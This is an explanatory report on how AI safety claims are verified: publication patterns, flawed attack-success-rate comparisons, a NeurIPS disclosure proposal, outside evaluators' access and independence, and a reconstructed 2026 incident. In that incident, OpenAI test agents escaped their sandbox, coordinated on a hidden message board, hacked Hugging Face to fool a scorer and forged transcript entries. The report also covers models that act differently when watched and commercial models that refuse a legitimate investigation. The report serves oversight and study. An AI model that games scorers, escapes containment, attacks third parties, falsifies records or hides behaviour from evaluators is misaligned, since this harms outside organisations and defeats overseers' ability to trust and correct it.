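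In smaller samples closer to frontier AI safety, a much smaller share of the work is peer-reviewed. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) surveys 50 papers on the security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using tools. Of these, 10 had appeared in peer-reviewed venues, 37 were preprints and three were laboratory publications. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reviews work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. None of the work it cites on safety cases for alignment had gone through formal peer review, probably because the field works to short deadlines. Academics and nonprofits wrote some of these papers, so the samples don't measure companies' publishing habits alone. But they suggest that people often use research on new and urgent safety questions before it has been peer-reviewed.

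Strauss and colleagues compared research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with research from six leading American universities. They found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability published between January 2020 and March 2025. After adjusting for shared authorship, they calculated that these topics made up 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 12% of the universities'. The companies' generative AI papers drew 78 citations per paper, compared with 22 for the universities'.

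The companies concentrated on training models to behave as intended and on testing them before release, while the universities wrote much more about ethics and bias. Neither group wrote much about harm from systems already in use. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' covered areas such as misinformation, persuasion, medicine and finance. The universities produced 53 papers on misinformation and the companies eight. No paper from either group studied whether people become addicted to AI systems or form relationships with them.

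Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' choices to commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. They may be right, but their method somewhat exaggerates the gap because they searched only titles and abstracts for keywords and excluded system cards, where developers report some of their work on persuasion. A more serious problem is that the companies hold the records of how people use their products, so a university team can design a better study of addiction and still have no data for it.

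*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024), an older count, shows a similar gap. It found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. None covered either of two approaches that academics and civil society were exploring.

Counts like these cannot show how hard a company works on safety. A commenter on the LessWrong post *how much of ai labs research is safety* points out that the laboratories publish little of their work on frontier language models, so outsiders don't know the total and can't calculate safety's share of it.

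### When attack success rates mislead

Reviewers can also miss errors that the paper gives enough information to spot. Developers and researchers often test safeguards by red teaming, or attacking a model to make it misbehave, and report an attack success rate. Readers then compare the rates to decide which model is safer or which attack is stronger. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these comparisons are meaningless because the rates measure different things.

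The name "attack success rate" is part of the problem. The rate is usually the share of harmful requests that eventually got a harmful answer, so attackers who try each request more often will get a higher rate against the same model. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer each time someone sends it a certain prompt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.99^*k*.

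| Attempts | Chance of at least one harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 392 | 98% |

The last row uses the number of attempts in a real study. The study tried its own attack under 49 settings, eight times each, and used the most promising of the 392 answers to each prompt. It gave a rival attack one final answer per prompt. Its own attack scored 89% and the rival scored 31%. The study concluded that its attack was more effective, which may be true, but scores based on such unequal numbers of answers can't show it.

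Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often an attacker could succeed just by repeating a prompt. They took 160 prompts from another study and sent each one unaltered, 50 times, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, which they set to give highly random answers. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The original study had reported success rates of 31% for a single attempt and 88% for its best sophisticated attack, which also got about 50 attempts. The two teams scored the answers differently, so the gap between 83% and 88% is weak evidence that the sophisticated attack works better. Much of a sophisticated attack's apparent power may come from repeated attempts.

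Scoring causes another problem. Researchers often use software, called a judge, to decide whether an answer is harmful, and the judge may make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models are equally unsafe and the judge is 80% accurate on both. For 100 answers from each model, their figures work out like this:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
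| Answers that are really harmful | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful answers the judge catches | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless answers the judge flags by mistake | 8 | 15 |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

Model A looks safer only because the judge flags fewer of its answers, whether or not they are harmful. More tests would not help, because the same bias would affect them too. Researchers need to check the judge against human decisions separately for each model, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers rarely do this.

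Some of the prompts are also poor tests. One supposedly harmful prompt in the set of 160 is a request to explain how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of the ten prompts about political activities.

The same questions apply to a developer's own before-and-after figures. Anthropic reported a lower rate of sandbox-breaking for Mythos 5.2 than for 5.1. This is good evidence of improvement if the company used the same scenarios, the same number of attempts and scoring that worked equally well on both models. Readers need the details of the test to check this.

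### The proposal for NeurIPS

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to require such details. They hold that claims with more at stake should need better evidence, and that safety claims have more at stake because companies use them to justify releases and governments use them to write rules. They find that in practice these claims come with weaker evidence, which they call an "evidential inversion". Other researchers can usually get the code, model and test images behind an ordinary image-recognition result, but when a company claims that red-teamers found its model gave no dangerous help with weapons, they may get a few paragraphs and no description of the procedure.

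Vishwarupe and colleagues based this ranking on their own judgement rather than measurement, though Chaudhury's audit and the transparency index support their view that outsiders get too little information. Their best example is Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two British institutes published evaluations. Outsiders still could not reproduce the safety findings, because Anthropic had redacted key sections and relied heavily on internal methods. Vishwarupe and colleagues chose this case because they knew of no release with more cooperative disclosure.

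A test can give wrong results even if it has to stay secret, as a company might say of the most dangerous tests. Besides the problems in attack success rates, Vishwarupe and colleagues cite experiments in which frontier models gave dishonest answers that fooled every monitor that checked only the models' outputs for jailbreaks. Scientists normally catch such errors by rerunning the test, so a claim is weaker when nobody can rerun the test behind it, however good the reason for secrecy.

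The last premise is that NeurIPS can change what researchers disclose. The conference introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019 and an ethics statement in 2020, and other leading conferences followed.

Under the proposal, authors would attach a claim inventory to their paper, listing every safety claim, the evidence needed to check it, and how much of that evidence they can share. They would also state the model version tested, the setting, the safeguards and the uncertainty. The strength of each claim would then depend on the tier of disclosure.

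| Tier | What the authors share | What they may claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Everything needed to rerun the test | Whatever the evidence supports |
| 2. Controlled | Sensitive material with a confidential panel, plus a public summary | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| 3. Restricted | Only the claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background information, but not that a model is below a threshold or fit for release |

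The most important rule covers Tier 3, where authors can't show their evidence even in confidence. They may still mention the result, but they must weaken the claim to fit what others can check. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "right-scaling".

An invented paper about a model's ability to help with weapons illustrates the tiers. Its authors report that refusals on a public test rose from 71% to 94%, a claim that belongs in Tier 1. They also claim that the model stayed below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret prompts. A panel examines the prompts and supports the claim, but notes that the authors did not test the model as an agent or check whether it recognised that it was being tested. The panel also finds that the software judge disagreed with human judges on about 8% of a sample. The authors say that 90 days of monitoring found no escalation in incidents, but they cannot share the records,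 so readers may treat this as context but not as a reason to release the model.

The first year would need only five extra questions on the author checklist. In the second year, a panel of five to seven people would examine at most five papers, which would take 200 to 300 hours in total. Accepted papers would carry a tier label from the third year, and the conference could reject authors who claimed a need for secrecy in bad faith.

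Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that confidential review addresses most of the concern about dangerous information, and that medical ethics boards already work in a similar way with patients' data. They answer the objection that a model may behave differently in real use by saying that authors must state the test conditions, though this only discloses the uncertainty and does not reduce it.

To limit conflicts of interest, they would bar panel members from judging anyone they had written with in the past five years. This is sensible, but strict recusal would further reduce the number of people available to serve. They admit that few people are qualified and that some of those have ties to the companies.

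### Documents that nobody submits

A larger weakness of the proposal is that a conference has no power over documents that companies never submit to it. Vishwarupe and colleagues come close to addressing this when they consider whether frontier companies need NeurIPS at all. They answer that the companies submit their most significant technical work there because peer review gives it a legitimacy that a corporate report lacks. The record is more mixed. They describe three dominant alignment methods as published "at or around NeurIPS", but they cite one of them, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, as a preprint.

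They also say the proposal covers only claims for which authors want the legitimacy of peer review. System cards, risk reports and launch announcements therefore fall outside it, as does the disclosure around Mythos Preview, their main example of the problem.

Stricter rules might move claims out of reviewed papers. A company could submit a new testing method to NeurIPS and put any conclusion about release in the system card instead. In response to a similar objection, Vishwarupe and colleagues say that if a company can't meet even the Tier 2 requirements, readers learn something about its claim. But readers learn this only if the company submits the claim for review.

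The tiers could still be useful outside conferences. For example, Anthropic's statement that Opus 5.5 lacks CB-2 capabilities would qualify for Tier 2 if an independent panel could examine the tests behind it. Otherwise it would be in Tier 3, and Anthropic could not use it to justify the release. A government or a large customer could apply that rule to a system card today and, unlike a conference, could refuse to approve or buy the model until the developer showed the evidence.

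### What can correct a claim instead

For claims that skip peer review, public criticism is the quickest check. Critics need no invitation, and they can find errors of reasoning that the original authors and reviewers missed. Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis of the novice biology trial changed what readers could infer from the trial because they had the participants' transcripts and notebooks. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the existing records were not detailed enough to reanalyse. A critic of a system card usually has even less material, and the developer has no duty to reply.

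Conferences could give criticism more standing. Schaeffer and colleagues propose a "Refutations and Critiques" track, where reviewers would assess challenges to earlier research and the conference would publish the good ones. They include a sample submission about a paper that ICLR selected for a talk in 2025. Such a track could help correct a flawed method that several developers rely on, but the developers would not have to revise their system cards, and critiques would be published only on the conference's schedule.

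Expert syntheses address a different error, reading too much into a single result. The best known is the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Vishwarupe and colleagues quote its 2026 edition as concluding that reliable safety testing before release "has become harder to conduct", partly because models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour. That is a reason to doubt any developer's reassuring score, even from a test that looks sound on its own.

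Experts writing a synthesis depend on the available research, some of which has not been peer reviewed either. The unreviewed work on safety cases in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* comes from a list that draws partly on the International AI Safety Report's citations. A synthesis also dates quickly. The report's 2026 edition came out in February, two months before Mythos Preview and seven before Astra, so it could warn readers about claims of that kind but not assess the evidence for either model.

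## Outside evaluators, their access and their independence

An outside evaluator is an organisation that tests another developer's models or examines that developer's evidence. Unlike peer reviewers, who judge a paper, evaluators can use the model, often before its release, when a bad result could still change the company's decision. They usually need the company's permission, and the terms of access determine which safety claims they can check.

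### Who tests frontier models

Two of the best-known evaluators are government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both began as AI Safety Institutes, and in 2024 they jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model completed 90% of the non-expert cyber tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level ones. The testers also got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked. That model is long out of date, but the exercise shows that a government body, which doesn't sell the product, can publish findings about a weak safeguard. The US institute worked under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

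Most of the specialists are small research organisations. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, and Redwood Research works on the same danger. Apollo Research looks for models that secretly work against their developers' intentions, Transluce examines how models behave and how well others test them, and SecureBio covers biology. Commercial firms include Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, and Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture.

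A developer may use several kinds of evaluator for one model. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo and the firm Pattern Labs as its outside partners on key risks, and gave its o3 model as an example. The field is still small. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, estimates that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

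### From invitation to publication

An outside evaluation usually begins when a developer invites the evaluator. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of which METR carried out in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, that anyone can download. An evaluator can test a closed model uninvited once it is on sale, but by then the developer has already decided to release it.

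The evaluator and the company then agree on terms. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published post. Evaluators also restrict information among their own staff; METR (2026) sorts it into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

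OpenAI gave METR the finished model and a "railfree" version. It also provided a setup guide, answers to a questionnaire about the company's risks, and access to the model's raw chain of thought (the unedited text in which it reasons before answering). METR cautioned that its main measurement depended heavily on its analytical choices.

Evaluators rarely get as much time as they want. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra for five business days before its release and cut back its plans to fit, but got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, and he expects this to get worse.

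Developers usually see the findings before the public does, but their power over the text varies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control. OpenAI had more power over the GPT-5.6 Sol post, because the whole post needed its approval.

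### What each level of access can test

Readers often learn that outsiders "tested" a model but not what access the testers had. That access greatly affects how much readers can conclude from a good result.

| Access | Claims the evaluator can test | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | The safeguards block harmful requests | Whether a refusal hides a dangerous ability |
| The model without safeguards, ideally with its raw reasoning | The model is below a capability threshold | Whether the released version is safe, or how the company uses the model internally |
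| Internal records and staff interviews | The company followed its policy, understands an incident or has kept the remaining risk low | Anything that depends on records the company withholds |

If an evaluator asks the public product for help with a cyberattack and it refuses, the evaluator learns something about the safeguards but little about the model's ability. OpenAI (2026) therefore lowers the safeguards for some outside cyber tests, which can be dangerous. In August 2026, the company disclosed that its models had acted beyond the intended boundaries in two outside partners' tests.

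Evaluators can also examine a developer's argument instead of testing its model. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that section using additional non-public material and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic might still have been right about the risk, for reasons it had not set out. But it had presented its case as sufficient, and readers had no comparable outside assessment until METR published its review in May.

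### Redaction rights

A redaction right is a developer's contractual power to remove non-public information from an evaluator's report. It is weaker than a veto, which can stop publication. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes a three-tier system of evaluators that Anthropic is building. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the third also get employee-like access, with similar publication rights.

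SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is in the first tier, so Anthropic could block an unfavourable review. A favourable review from SecureBio will therefore be weaker evidence than one from METR, which is in the third tier.

Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. But a trade secret can also be evidence about risk. If an evaluator concludes that a training method taught a model to hide its mistakes, for example, the details of the method are the best support for that finding, but a competitor would also like to know them.

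Anthropic may require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Critics doubt that the categories will stay narrow. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, predicts that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* also quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He thinks a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has already failed on safety.

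METR responds by publishing the limits of its own work. On 14 October 2026 it proposed that developers should allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. METR told Reuters that its report on Anthropic would describe its scope, access and other limitations. The *Frontier Risk Report* had already stated that the companies made no redactions important to METR's conclusions beyond those explicitly noted in the text. Such a statement is useful because readers can't otherwise tell a trivial deletion from a crucial one. They still have to trust METR, but it has less reason than the developer to play down a problem.

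### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

METR takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments and relies mainly on donations. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier companies. But it uses significant amounts of free computing from developers. It acknowledged in a report that free computing and work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with those developers.

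Some of the ties are personal. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that people who worked directly on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. Its founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI for three years and left in 2022. She told TIME, in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, that she wanted a neutral third party to develop evaluations, and that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. A career like hers can leave an evaluator with sympathy for the companies or an informed distrust of them, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

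Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He argues that METR has too few staff, that it would probably have to withdraw if held to the conflict-of-interest rules for financial auditors, and that it has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. The first two objections apply to much of the field. Robin Bloomfield, a safety expert who has worked on nuclear systems and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. A strict independence rule could therefore exclude everyone qualified to do the work.

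METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. In May, METR rejected Anthropic's argument about automated research, and five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. METR was therefore able to publish an unwelcome conclusion and keep working with the company, though one critical review can't show how many other criticisms METR softened or never made.

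The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and can decline to renew an engagement. An evaluator can also end the engagement, but it then loses access to the models it exists to study, and the company can still release the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and "can almost dictate terms". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be.

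Commercial firms have a further conflict. Accenture evaluates Anthropic's models but also works with a different part of Anthropic to get businesses to adopt the company's AI tools. According to NPR, the companies' announcements of the evaluation partnership did not address this. Apollo's ties to OpenAI are scientific, as the two have worked together on stress-testing training methods meant to prevent scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. That experience should help Apollo ask better questions, but Apollo may also end up judging techniques it helped refine.

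### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same.

Anthropic has largely kept this promise for one evaluator. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. According to Infobae, employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. In November, METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

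Accenture's position is less clear. In September, Anthropic announced its partnership with the firm as the field's first embedded evaluation, and NPR reported that the evaluators would have employee-like access. By mid-October, METR was the only evaluator in the top tier, and Anthropic described its other partnerships as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. The company signed up four assessors, each with a different, fairly narrow task.

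| Assessor | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether the company would notice | Four months, with restricted access to staff |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
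| Goodfire | Analyse what happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Most of these terms come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, in which thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that their access is nothing like an employee's. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

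The restrictions on talking to staff matter most. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a team of six working inside OpenAI under "scoped rules of access". If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. A worried employee would therefore have to raise a problem with OpenAI's knowledge, and OpenAI could then refuse to confirm it.

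Apollo did secure some protection. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, which lets readers know that information is missing, though not what it is.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that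 assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second, eight-week assessment in early 2027. It would cover how test results affect release decisions, which may bring the programme closer to the pledge.

Chiodo warns in Krywko's article that embedded auditors who have a desk and a badge and go to staff drinks may find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends. But he also insists that auditors need access to people above all, because someone who receives a million documents is no better off than someone who receives none. He is probably right on both points, so the access evaluators most need is also the kind most likely to compromise their independence.

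Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Both involve daily contact, but Anthropic has the authority to send its evaluators away, which a bank can't do with its examiners.

### What tests can't show

Even a fully independent evaluator with unlimited access would be limited by the science of evaluation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results apply much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said the problem grows as researchers move from single models to systems of several agents, because the results have more sources of variation.

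A model can pass every test and still misbehave at a low rate. Suppose an evaluator runs 300 independent scenarios and the model never misbehaves. If its true rate of misbehaviour were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is below 0.1%, since a model with that rate would pass all 300 scenarios about 74% of the time. Over a million uses, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures. SecureBio had four days with Astra, which left little time for more tests.

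This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use, which is increasingly doubtful. In August 2026, Transluce reported an experiment that kept the task the same but varied the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but when the user appeared to work for an AI company, the model tended to answer more cautiously and to reason longer and more critically. An embedded evaluator working through a company account could easily look like such an employee.

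Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, the head of Transluce, told Krywko that newer ones no longer do. Access to the raw chain of thought is therefore less useful than it was for catching this behaviour. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that the field is losing the ability to evaluate models when they believe nobody is watching.

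Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that this won't help anyone anticipate new problems. Evaluators probably need both to sample real use and to anticipate new problems, but sampling real use depends on internal records that most of them still can't see.

None of the evaluators concludes that testing is pointless. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, told NPR that test results are among the best evidence about the safety of AI models. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they are not doing it to pursue a long-term goal beyond that task.

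The developer's own tests have the same scientific weaknesses, and the developer also profits from a favourable result. An outside test is therefore worth having even when short and narrow. It is more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out, because a single confirmed failure can disprove a safety claim, while a few days of testing without a failure prove very little.

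## How the record of an incident is established

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had designed the environment to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The intrusion showed that this safeguard had failed, but it took another six weeks to work out who was responsible, how large the attack was and why the agents had done it. The account changed several times during those weeks.

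### From detection to attribution

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, when its monitoring software flagged the intrusion. The software uses language models to pick out real threats from routine warnings. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Three days later, it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which reported that an autonomous AI system had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had informed law enforcement but did not know which model had carried out the attack.

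Other developers' safeguards slowed Hugging Face's investigation. The company first tried to analyse the attack records with commercial models, which refused because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert in OpenAI's network led its staff to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software. They saw no link to Hugging Face until 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison,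 2026) reconstructs this exchange from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference on 5 August.

This attribution is unusually well supported because Hugging Face's investigators had independently found the same outside account, along with the name of an OpenAI server. Neither company could have made the match from its own records alone. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

### The warnings before the attack

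On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report showing that the problem had begun months earlier. In May, agents in training started using an internal software store as a message board, leaving messages there for one another, and on 26 May they used the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access at around that time. On 27 June an alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

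The agents' activity crashed the store on 4 July. Responders found signs that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. They made repairs and let the tests resume on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the July response did not know that the message board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant. The company concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and says it is still reviewing why they didn't.

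The dates also cast doubt on part of the July announcement, in which OpenAI (2026) said its benchmarks ran in "a highly isolated environment", because agents in its research systems had first got around the internet restrictions eight weeks earlier. OpenAI had also called the more capable of the two models involved "pre-release", but it corrected this a week later, saying the model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release.

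### How large the attack was

METR and Redwood Research published a joint report on the same day as OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline, which counts actions instead of agents and covers about 17,600 actions that the company was able to recover. OpenAI reported that agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories.

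These figures are compatible because they measure different things. The dates are also compatible, since Hugging Face's timeline starts on 9 July and includes the agents' use of other organisations' systems as a launchpad, while OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face itself from 11 July.

### What the agents wanted

The accounts differ more on motive. In July OpenAI announced that its models had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had worked out how to produce the correct answers anyway, but expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer reached by a forbidden route.

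They were wrong, because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted their answers and passed without attacking anyone.

OpenAI's August post combines both explanations. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident, but also reports that most of the agents already had the correct answer and that many continued because of what they believed about the scorer. Agents that already have the answers have little reason to steal them, so the explanation from METR and Redwood fits the evidence better. The difference matters for prevention because keeping answers out of reach would not stop an agent that wants to deceive whoever marks its work.

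Early reports also made the agents seem less aware of wrongdoing than the transcripts later showed. In July, Fortune (2026) suggested that they may not have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face could see what the agents did but not their reasoning. In the transcripts, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, then joined it to help the group.

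### Why it happened

OpenAI identified four patterns behind the incident: cheating to earn a higher score, persisting on tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and agents adopting one another's goals. Its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Wijk and colleagues agree that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI also found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced the behaviour. This may be the most important finding for anyone assessing OpenAI's next model, but it rests on OpenAI's own analysis because METR and Redwood had agreed not to investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

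OpenAI also claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues thought one of these safeguards, the cyber classifiers, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not test this either.

### What each investigator could see

| Investigator | Evidence available | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own logs, and the agents' logs from an outside system they had used | The agents' reasoning, instructions and training |
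| OpenAI | Transcripts, training records, security alerts and its own staff | Hugging Face's internal records, except what Hugging Face shared |
| METR and Redwood | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, the main message board and interviews with nine researchers | Most events before 7 July or after 13 July, direct access to OpenAI's systems, and the main model |

OpenAI had more of the evidence than anyone else, and it also had the most to lose from that evidence. It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers and did not publish its own report alongside the other two.

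METR and Redwood sent three people to OpenAI's offices for six days in total, instead of the two OpenAI had planned. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts covering the vast majority of agents on the board. They substantially revised their report as a result.

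Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the outside report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37. But many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues couldn't read them all themselves and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents. The model made errors that took them some time to catch, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They did not notice it lying but could not rule it out.

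The agents had also altered some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts contained faked entries, which showed an agent running one command when it had run another. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. More skilful forgeries would have been harder to find, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigators' report except the broad scope and terms of the investigation, and it allowed them to quote no more than 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators state that, apart from what the text notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their decisions about the draft. They stand by their conclusions, but their wording is probably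 gentler than that of investigators who don't need an invitation.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash. In July, METR had described a broader inquiry that, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, would trace misbehaviour to specific training runs and check whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR expected this to take weeks or months and thought a narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner. The August report covers an investigation of the narrower kind.

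### The Medicare portal

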